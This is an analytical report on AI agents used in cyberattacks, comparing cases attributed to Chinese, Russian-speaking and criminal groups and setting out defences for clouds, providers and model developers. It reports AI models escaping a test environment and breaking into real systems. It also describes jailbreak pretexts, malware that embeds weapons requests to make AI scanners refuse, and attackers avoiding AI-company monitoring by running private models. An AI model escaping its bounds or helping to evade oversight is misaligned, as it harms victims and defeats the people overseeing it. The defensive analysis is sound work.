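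The variety of SilkParasite's malware doesn't prove that the group used AI. A well-staffed team could write malware in four languages without it, and Chinese groups often share tools, so SilkParasite may have obtained some of its malware from others. Uren writes that a single group created all seven families, which goes beyond what Bitdefender established. Uren's larger point, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that publishing a group's malware once set the group back significantly because it had to build replacements, but does much less damage if the group can build them quickly with AI.

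### How UNC6508 compares

The table compares the main cases with UNC6508's model.

| Case | Where the model ran | Who could see its use | How researchers found it | How much it did alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's service | Anthropic | Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service | An estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, with people approving important steps |
| Hong Kong servers | Not stated | The company running DeepSeek, if the attackers used a hosted service; Anthropic, if they also used a Claude model | Hunt.io traced related malware and found an open directory | Running commands, reworking exploits and making fake login pages; no estimate of its share |
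| SilkParasite | Unknown | The AI company, if the group used a commercial service | Bitdefender investigated an infection, then inferred the use of AI from the malware and bait documents | Helped people write malware; no sign that it ran any part of an intrusion |
| UNC6508 | Victims' clouds | The victim, if it found the machine | Not published | Unknown |

Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's model, and Hunt.io could read the other attackers' logs because they had left directories open. More careful groups are less likely to leave such evidence. SilkParasite could have used agents for some of its work without Bitdefender finding any trace of them, because Bitdefender had the group's malware but not its workspace.

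Chinese groups had used AI agents in intrusions before September 2026. GTG-1002's agents had broken into real organisations a year earlier, whereas the CC Switch pipeline in Google's report had no known victims. The group behind that pipeline used several companies' models, as SecFlow's operator had done before.

UNC6508 ran its model on its victims' machines. None of these other companies had described a Chinese group doing that. Hunt.io probably wouldn't have found the model with its method, which depends on attackers leaving their own servers open to the internet.

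## Do Chinese groups lead in the use of AI agents for hacking?

Nobody has shown that Chinese groups lead in using AI agents for hacking. The first espionage campaign that a company disclosed as run largely by AI agents was Chinese, but the most automated attack Google has described came from Russian speakers, and the best-known live case in its September report came from a suspected thief. The known cases are also a poor basis for ranking countries because they include only the attackers researchers can see.

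### Who says that they lead?

The claim that Chinese groups lead doesn't seem to come from Google. No outlet quotes a passage from the September report that ranks countries. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said in a statement carried by Cybersecurity Dive that people could now assume all attackers were using AI. In remarks to SiliconANGLE, he gave criminals as an example of attackers who would favour speed.

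The impression that Chinese groups lead probably comes from headlines. NBC News led with Chinese hackers running AI on stolen networks, and several general news outlets did much the same. The summary line of *Google Says Chinese Hackers Are Weaponizing AI to Infiltrate US Networks* (Charles, 2026) describes Chinese hackers "using AI bots to target US AI networks", which conflates UNC6508's use of a model with its interest in stealing AI research. Security publications mostly led with other subjects from the same report. SiliconANGLE chose the six-hour credential theft, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* focused on attacks on the AI tools that programmers use. Even the NBC story, in Morris's summary, attributes the use of agents to "intelligence agencies and cybercrime groups" and doesn't put China ahead.

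Google came closer to claiming that Chinese groups lead in its May report. That report singled out groups linked to both China and North Korea, but only for their interest in using AI to find vulnerabilities.

Others have made bolder claims. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI a force multiplier for China's cyberattacks, report says* summarises a March 2026 report by the security company Flashpoint, which found Chinese state-sponsored groups using agents in attacks. Flashpoint's own phrase was "force multiplier for the modern adversary", which isn't specific to China. Tom Uren's November 2025 column, which has the boldest title, predicted that AI-powered espionage would favour China.

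### The case that they do

Google has named more groups from China than from any other country. In January 2025, it counted more than 20 Chinese groups using Gemini, about twice as many as from Iran. Coverage of the September 2026 report describes five Chinese groups and one or two each from Iran and North Korea.

But China also has a lot of hackers. Bloomberg Government's *'Most Prevalent' Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025) quotes Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, speaking about intrusions in general, calling one Chinese group, UNC5221, "the most prevalent adversary in the US over the past several years". As an invented example, suppose China had 60 active groups and another country had 15, and a third of the groups in each used agents. Analysts who found all the groups using agents would count 20 from China and five from the other country, even though groups in both countries were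 equally likely to use them.

The earlier agent cases are better evidence. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025, and by May 2026 a suspected Chinese group had used agents against a Japanese technology firm. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from the security company Tenable, groups seven agent incidents under three actors, two of whom appear to be Chinese speakers. One of these two took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days in the campaign against Taiwan. The third actor, JADEPUFFER, automated the extortion of database owners. Tenable's list is a selection of incidents, so the proportion of Chinese speakers on it may not be typical.

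Agents may also suit the way China spies, as Uren (2025) argues in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*. Agents work quickly but make mistakes. A group stealing industrial secrets can accept those mistakes, because if it fails at one company it can try another. An agency that wants to spy on Vladimir Putin has no alternative target, so it is better off with a slow, careful operation. Uren therefore expected countries that hack widely and tolerate risk to adopt agents first, naming North Korea and China, and expected Western agencies to use AI more as an assistant.

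Uren's prediction is about the short term and mainly compares China with Western governments. It is no reason to rank China ahead of criminals, since Uren also lists ransomware gangs among those who would benefit.

The argument also doesn't fit how some Chinese groups hack. UNC5221 stays hidden in its victims' networks for more than a year on average, according to Bloomberg Government, and UNC6508 did something similar at the medical research university. Groups like these would lose a lot if a clumsy agent exposed them.

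Hultquist drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trade-off, saying in CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at 'all stages' of attack cycle*, about Google's February 2026 report, that spies might have little use for faster, larger operations if these were also easier to detect. On average, Hultquist expected AI to help small criminal groups more than state hackers. News Radio 570 WWNC reports that Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, the company that exposed Chinese military hackers years ago, has also warned that AI will put sophisticated attacks within reach of smaller criminal groups.

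### The six-hour credential theft

The September report's most developed example of a real attack fits Hultquist's view. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud and used it to steal login credentials from others. GTIG suspects the motive was money.

The attacker's agents followed prepared playbooks as they searched for vulnerable systems and collected credentials. They fixed errors and changed internet addresses without help. Because the traffic came from the victim's cloud, it seemed to come from a legitimate organisation. The agents compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

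According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers thought the operation was significant for its speed and independence rather than its techniques, which were familiar. The speed is a little hard to interpret because outlets measure it from different points. ITPro includes the break-in in the six hours, while Infosecurity Magazine starts counting after it. The second version fits better with Google's statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, that the attacker took under six hours to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign. The playbooks were "preconfigured", so they may have been written earlier, and the six hours may not include that time either.

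The published accounts of Google's report describe only one campaign that took less than six hours, but Morris and WWNC both write that "some campaigns" are now that fast.

The attacker's framework took far less work than the one behind the 2025 attacks with Claude, which its Chinese builders put a great deal of effort into. If a thief can build a useful framework in an afternoon, a head start in building them may not be much of an advantage for long.

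GTIG hasn't said where the thief lives. It could be China, so the case doesn't show that another country is ahead. It does show that an attacker with no reported government backing could run agents successfully in a live attack, at a time when the two Chinese groups building attack software had no known victims.

### TeamPCP and Recon

SecurityWeek attributes the six-hour theft to TeamPCP, the criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780. This is probably a mistake. The sentence it quotes from Google refers only to "the threat actor". SiliconANGLE, ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine all describe TeamPCP separately and leave the thief unnamed. Google uses its label for TeamPCP elsewhere in the report, so it would be odd to omit it here if TeamPCP were the thief. Hultquist also used the six-hour theft as an example of what criminals would do before telling SiliconANGLE that groups like TeamPCP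 were a newer category.

The confusion is understandable, since TeamPCP also steals credentials for money. But it does this mainly by tampering with free software that other programmers build into their products, a method called a supply chain attack. In March 2026 it tampered with LiteLLM, which many developers use to connect their software to AI models. It has since carried out large-scale compromises on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, three popular sites for downloading software components. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the group sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals.

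TeamPCP's malware hides files in folders that belong to AI coding assistants, where a programmer is unlikely to look. Some samples also contain extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make an AI security scanner refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code underneath. TeamPCP has published some of its malware, and GTIG expects others to copy its methods. This matters for the security of AI systems, but it isn't evidence that the group runs agents.

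Reporters also confuse the six-hour theft with Recon, the system GTIG found on an exposed command-and-control server. International Business Times describes the theft in the same sentence as Recon's dashboard, which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets. CyberInsider says GTIG discovered Recon "separately", and Infosecurity Magazine lists the two as different examples.

Recon is designed for agents that harvest credentials. Shortly after GTIG identified the server, a working dashboard replaced the folder GTIG had been able to browse, so the operator was apparently still developing Recon while GTIG watched. No account identifies the operator or specifies how many of the 23,800 secrets the agents collected by themselves.

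| Case | Who was behind it | What happened | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour theft | An unnamed, suspected financially motivated actor | Thousands of credentials stolen from a base in a victim's cloud | Ran the scanning and theft, fixed errors and changed addresses |
| Recon | Nobody named | More than 23,800 secrets on an exposed server | Meant to find and harvest credentials; their share of the work is unknown |
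| TeamPCP | A criminal group, UNC6780 | Tampering with software that other programmers use | None described; the group attacks AI tools |

The published accounts don't link any of the three to China.

### Iran, North Korea and Russia

Coverage of the September report contains much less about other governments' hackers. Calanque Ion, an Iranian group also known as APT42, used Gemini and other AI tools to find targets' email addresses, research people using public sources and translate messages meant to deceive them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the group also tried to use AI to work out how a piece of software was built. Basin Castle, one of the Chinese groups, was getting similar help from AI.

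In another Iranian case, hackers used Gemini to create deepfakes to deceive people. Gizmodo reports that they let the model choose details such as camera angles and studio lighting instead of refining the picture through repeated prompts. Gizmodo calls this autonomous, but the model was composing pictures, not helping to break into systems.

North Korea's Midnight Neptune used AI at several stages of its cryptocurrency thefts, according to SecurityWeek, which gives no examples of agents at work. The clearest North Korean use of agents comes from Google's May report. Secure Blink's *Google discovers AI engineered zero day exploit bypassing security stacks* identifies the group that sent thousands of prompts to analyse flaws and check exploits as APT45, and says it used agent frameworks, including OpenClaw. That puts North Korean hackers somewhere near the Chinese groups that were building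 tools, although checking whether an exploit works is a long way from running an intrusion. (Recon's server also held an OpenClaw folder, but OpenClaw is publicly available, so this doesn't connect the two.)

Gizmodo lists Russia among the countries whose hackers were adopting agents, but gives no Russian example. In 2025, the Russian group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware ran an AI model's commands directly, so in that respect it was more automatic than anything in the September accounts of Basin Castle or Ravine Castle.

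Of the government-linked groups in the September coverage, only the Chinese ones were building software to automate an intrusion. The difference is real but small, because it is based on two unfinished projects.

### What Google reported in November

On 16 November, ten weeks later, Google published its next report, titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The system that crossed this threshold was exploit_agent, which writes exploits for flaws soon after software makers patch them.

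Otto explains that exploit_agent combines several agents and uses both leading commercial models and models run locally. The operators also had scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and planting webshells, which let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers. Data on the operators' server suggested that they were targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education.

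Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) had already reported that Anthropic had found the first documented "fully automated cyberattack", referring to the attacks with Claude. But people approved the important steps in those attacks, whereas Google says exploit_agent needed no such approval.

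One of the Russian-language comments in the operators' code was an instruction on where to enter the keys for AI services. People speak Russian in many countries, and such comments are no better evidence of a government's involvement than the Chinese notes that other companies found on servers in Hong Kong. The case therefore doesn't show that Russia leads, just as the six-hour theft doesn't show that any country does.

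In the November report, Otto also mentions a China-nexus group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Otto devotes one sentence to the group and reports no victims. It could be one of the two groups in the September report or a third. Its framework was still being built while exploit_agent was attacking real websites.

One other finding could involve Chinese spies. Google saw attackers use CAIRN and PentAGI, two free attack frameworks, to target an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. These would be natural targets for China, but also for several other governments, and Otto doesn't report who was responsible.

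Exploit_agent also supports Hultquist's doubts about agents in espionage. Otto says such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

### Why the known cases can't rank countries

Researchers learn about agents in three main ways, and each leaves out a different set of attackers.

AI companies can see how people use their services. Just Security argues that Anthropic found and stopped the attacks that used Claude only because the hackers chose a proprietary model. If they had run an open-weight model privately, no AI company would have seen their prompts.

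In *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, GTIG predicted that attackers would avoid mainstream public models when they automated intrusions, "denying us a means of observing their adoption". It added that the most sophisticated attackers would be the hardest to observe. Attackers also give up less capability by avoiding those models than they once did. CyberScoop cites a December 2025 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open models catch up with the best commercial ones within four to eight months.

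Researchers also find servers that attackers have left open to the internet, as with Recon. They catch careless attackers this way, but a competent intelligence agency could run dozens of agents for years without exposing its files.

Incident responders see only the break-ins that victims notice and report, so they are more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones. Mandiant's clients also aren't a random sample of the world's victims. A Chinese or Russian ministry that found an American AI agent in its network would be unlikely to ask an American company to investigate.

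The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups in each of two countries run agents. In the first country they use commercial models, and researchers catch 40% of the groups. In the second they run private models on well-guarded servers, and researchers catch 5%. On average, researchers would find four groups in the first country and half a group in the second, so the first would seem far ahead.

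It isn't clear which way this distorts the picture of China. Several Chinese groups used American models, where American companies could catch them, which may make China look more active than countries whose hackers were more discreet. But Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, and groups that run those privately would be missing from the count. GTIG suspects it has found only one such group, UNC6508.

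These reports can't show who leads the world in hacking with AI agents, because they barely cover American and allied agencies. Google's reports on state hackers concentrate on China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Uren's prediction that Western agencies would use AI cautiously may be right, but there are no published cases to test it against.

Counting attempts would be no better than counting groups as a way to tell who leads. The makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. A country could produce many attempts like these and still have few hackers who could use an agent well.

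### Narrower claims that hold up

Google has publicly described more Chinese government-linked groups using AI than groups from any other country. The size of China's hacking effort and the attention Google pays to it may explain much of this.

Chinese groups also have the strongest published record of using agents for espionage against real organisations. Anthropic's 2025 case and the attack on the Japanese firm both involve groups that analysts linked to China, and Google has described nothing comparable by an Iranian, North Korean or Russian government group. Each link rests on one company's judgement, and GTIG only suspected that the group in the Japanese case was Chinese.

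UNC6508 seems to be the first Chinese group that any company has publicly linked to a privately run model in a victim's cloud. If GTIG is right about who installed the model, the group was an early user of a method that hides prompts from AI companies. That could make it a leader in concealment, but not in the use of agents, because nobody has shown that the model worked as an agent.

The published cases contradict the claim that Chinese groups run the most autonomous attacks. The Chinese hackers who used Claude still had to approve each major step, while exploit_agent's operators did not.

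## What can be done when the attacker's model runs in the victim's own cloud?

When Google caught a Chinese group using Gemini to design an attack framework, it disabled the group's assets. The developer of a model that UNC6508 has downloaded can't do the same. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The victim is in the best position to find and stop the model, followed by the cloud provider.

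### What AI companies can still do

Many attackers who use private models, such as the operators of exploit_agent, also use commercial ones. A group might use a small private model to read stolen email but want the best commercial model to write an exploit, and the company that runs the commercial model can see that request.

Google says it protects Gemini with classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse), safeguards within the model, and account closures. Each closed account can improve the other two defences, because Google uses what it learns from attackers to strengthen them. If one group gets help by pretending to be in a hacking competition, Google can make the same excuse less likely to work for the next group. Mitchell reports that Google also fed its observations from the September cases into its internal security controls.

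However, these defences are far from reliable. Talos, Cisco's threat research team, studied prompt logs and other files that attackers had left behind, and found that most of the attackers got models to comply without any sophisticated trick. Often they just claimed to own the equipment they were asking about. One attacker gave up on a restricted model and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task without refusing.

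Refusals can still slow an attacker down. One person in Talos's study was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android TVs. The model provided a basic version of the tool but repeatedly objected when asked to fix it. The person knew little about programming and constantly needed the model's help. A skilled spy could probably have fixed the tool without the model.

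Closing accounts also gives attackers a reason to move to private models, but leaving an account open means continuing to help someone break into organisations. A company might reasonably watch the account for a few days to identify the victims, then close it and warn them.

### What the victim can do

Protecting credentials is a good place to start. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise, such as the theft of a password or access token, underpinned 83% of compromises. CyberInsider advises organisations to restrict cloud credentials tightly and replace any that have leaked, so that the old ones stop working.

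Restricting a credential limits what a thief can do with it. Suppose a university's website uses a token to publish new pages. If the token can also create servers, whoever steals it can run a large AI model at the university's expense. If it can only publish pages, the thief can deface the website but will need another way to get a GPU.

The table shows what each precaution could catch if an intruder got in anyway.

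| Precaution | Trace it could catch | How an intruder might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Match every server to a named owner and project | A server that nobody asked for | Use a server that a researcher already rents |
| Set the GPU quota to zero for projects that don't need GPUs | A failed attempt to start a GPU machine, or a request for a higher quota | Use a project that already has GPUs, or a model small enough to run without one |
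| Send alerts about unusual spending and GPU use | A sudden cost, or a GPU working when its owner is away | Run the model briefly, during busy hours |
| Watch for large downloads and model files | A file of tens of gigabytes from a site where people share models | Copy the file from another server under a different name |
| Restrict and rotate credentials | Attempts to use an old password or do something the account isn't allowed to do | Steal the new password, or use a second account |
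| Review what a compromised account changed | New servers, administrators, scheduled jobs and email rules | Delete or alter the logs |

Matching servers to owners is probably the most useful of these for finding a hidden model. It works whether the model is large or small, and the investigator doesn't need to recognise the software. GPU quotas are easier to set up and can prevent the problem altogether, but they don't stop a model that runs on an ordinary server.

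The speed of the alerts matters too. A monthly bill might reveal a model that spies had left running for weeks, but it would have come too late to stop the thief who finished a campaign in under six hours. An hourly alert might have exposed that campaign while it was still running, if someone had read it promptly.

Sign-in alerts can miss an intruder with a valid password, because the intruder looks like the account's owner. UNC6508 signed in to its victim's administrator account from American IP addresses, so an alert for foreign sign-ins would have missed it. Ticong therefore recommends monitoring what the cloud's machines are doing as well as who has signed in.

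### What to do after finding the model

Ticong advises administrators who find an unexplained model to revoke active sessions and rotate exposed credentials before deleting it. A session keeps a user signed in after they enter a password, and changing the password doesn't always end it. Deleting the model's server while the intruder is still signed in alerts the intruder, who can then start another server or hide elsewhere in the network.

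Deleting the server may also destroy the best evidence of what the spies were doing. Talos's work was possible because tools such as Claude Code and Cursor leave prompt logs on the computers where people use them. Software for running open-weight models can also save prompts, depending on its settings, so a copy of the server's disk might show which documents the spies had asked the model to translate or summarise.

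The next step is to find out what else the intruder changed. Resetting a stolen password does not remove the servers and scheduled jobs that the intruder created with it, so a job could still start the model again every night. Ticong also recommends looking for new administrators and unfamiliar email-forwarding rules. In the REDCap campaign, that check could have led the university to the "Patroit" rule.

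This review depends on the logs, and an intruder with an administrator account may be able to erase them. Organisations can reduce the risk by sending copies to a separate account that their ordinary administrators can't alter. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) devotes a chapter to protecting this kind of evidence from sophisticated attackers. The logs also have to go back far enough, because an organisation that keeps them for 90 days can't reconstruct a break-in from two years ago.

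### Why research clouds are hard to protect

All of this is easier at a bank than at a university. A bank can require one department to approve every server, while hundreds of university laboratories may rent their own with grant money. Visiting researchers and students also come and go, so a server's listed owner may have already left.

Strict approval also has drawbacks. If a student has to wait two weeks for a GPU before a conference deadline, people in the laboratory will be tempted to share one account, and then nobody can tell who started a job. Blocking downloads of unfamiliar models would stop some legitimate research.

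A less disruptive approach is to give every server an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away, and shut it down unless its owner asks to keep it. An intruder who has taken over the owner's account can make that request, so for expensive machines it would be better to confirm the request by phone with the head of the laboratory. That might mean a few dozen calls a month, which is manageable for most universities. Expiry dates wouldn't catch an intruder who finished within the 30 days, or one who used a GPU that the laboratory was still using.

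### What the cloud provider can see and do

A cloud provider knows which customer started a machine, how many GPUs it has and where the sign-ins came from. It can usually measure how busy the machine is and how much data it sends and receives. It generally doesn't read the customer's files or inspect the work itself, partly because privacy laws and its own contracts protect data such as a hospital's patient records. Some customers also encrypt their data with keys the provider doesn't have. The provider may therefore know that a hospital's GPU was busy for three hours without knowing whether it was analysing X-rays or stolen email.

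When an account requests a higher GPU quota, the provider can check the request without looking at anyone's data. The intruder who used a stolen GitHub token in April made such a request, according to Mitchell, who doesn't report whether the provider granted it. A provider could hold large or unusual requests until a second person at the organisation, contacted through details already on file, confirms them. This would delay some legitimate work, and it wouldn't affect an intruder whose victim already had enough GPUs.

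Providers can look for abnormal use too, but most of what they find will be innocent. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers who use GPUs, and spies are running a model in the accounts of 20 of them. An automatic detector catches 90% of the spies and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers. (These numbers are invented.) It will produce:

20 × 0.9 = 18 correct alerts

99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

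About one alert in 57 is correct. If the provider shut down every flagged machine, it would interrupt service for roughly a thousand customers who had no intruder, including some hospitals, to stop 18 intrusions. Sending each customer a warning makes more sense, as long as it goes to someone who will investigate. If it goes to an account the intruder controls, the intruder can delete it.

The provider also sees many customers, so it might notice sign-ins from the same suspicious address at five unrelated universities. This would partly replace the warning an AI company could have given. But UNC6508 used an obfuscation network, which makes such comparisons much harder.

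### What developers can do before release

The developer of an open-weight model has to take precautions before publishing it. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that users can often remove such safeguards easily. A licence offers even weaker protection. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, attached restrictive terms to its Kimi K3 model, but spies who break into hospitals are unlikely to comply with a licence.

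A developer can also offer a model through its own service first, so that others can test it before the weights come out. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government institutes, examined what the model could do for a hacker. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

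One of the tests simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Forkast reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Outside testing can warn people about a model, but it prevents harm only if the developer is willing to delay or change the release.

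Moonshot did change its next release. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot compared several models on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

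| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain the model would have made without them. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

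That could matter more than it sounds, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Suppose an attack needs five such tasks in a row, the model gets one try at each, and the results are independent. The uncut version would succeed 61% of the time (0.905^5) and the released one 35% (0.81^5). Real attackers can try again, though, which would narrow the gap. They can also download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the test, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless its rivals do something similar.

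Attackers may also be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed from the model's training. This is harder than undoing a refusal, because the model has to learn something it was never taught. However, Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The cuts presumably affected that later stage, so whatever the base model knew about hacking is probably still there. A well-equipped group could train the model further on attack material, but training a model this large would be expensive.

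Kimi K3's size also makes it a poor choice for a hidden model in a victim's cloud. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so holding them in memory would take at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB each. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, those would cost $54 an hour, or almost $39,000 for a 30-day month, which few victims would overlook. Attackers are more likely to run such a model on their own servers.

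A model with less hacking skill wouldn't be much worse at translating a stolen document or picking out emails about a weapons programme. If UNC6508 wanted its model for work like that, cuts like Moonshot's wouldn't have hindered it. Such cuts also can't affect older models that people have already downloaded, which must include whatever UNC6508 was running before July.

### Should the United States restrict open-weight models?

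People who favour restrictions point out that a release can't be undone. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that is right, even when an AI company limits who can use its newest model for hacking, people will be able to download something comparable in less than a year.

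*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a July Axios report, says the Trump administration was considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models, instead of banning them outright. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively blocked American access to their technology without a licence. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

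Besides hacking, officials were worried that cheap Chinese models would win customers from American companies. Zhou links the talk of the Entity List to accusations of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on large numbers of answers from a competitor's model.

Opponents of a ban doubt that it would work. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could enforce one. An American ban would mostly affect Americans who follow the law and have little effect on a Chinese espionage group, which can download a model in China and copy it to a victim's cloud. A ban could make a Chinese model on a university's server look more suspicious, but the intruder could use an American open-weight model instead.

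Defenders use these models too. The best-known example is the response to the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, whose website is the main place to share open models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately relaxed. According to Talos, the models escaped their test environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and broke into working systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack while Washington was considering restrictions on models like it.

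With an open-weight model, a security team can examine malicious code without a commercial service refusing to help, and it doesn't have to send logs of the breach to an outside company. But one incident isn't enough evidence that defenders need Chinese models in particular. An American open-weight model, or a commercial one with special access for security teams, might have worked as well.

Hedlin accepts that open models are risky but wants the United States to develop safer ones so that the rest of the world doesn't depend on China's. This would give defenders and businesses an alternative but wouldn't do much to stop attackers, who would still choose whichever model was most useful to them.

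Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if they target the right points in the process. Advanced chips are one possible target, because training a large model takes many of them. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that such controls are hard to enforce. Chip controls could slow the development of future models but wouldn't affect those that are already public.

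The Chinese government has more influence over new releases because Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.
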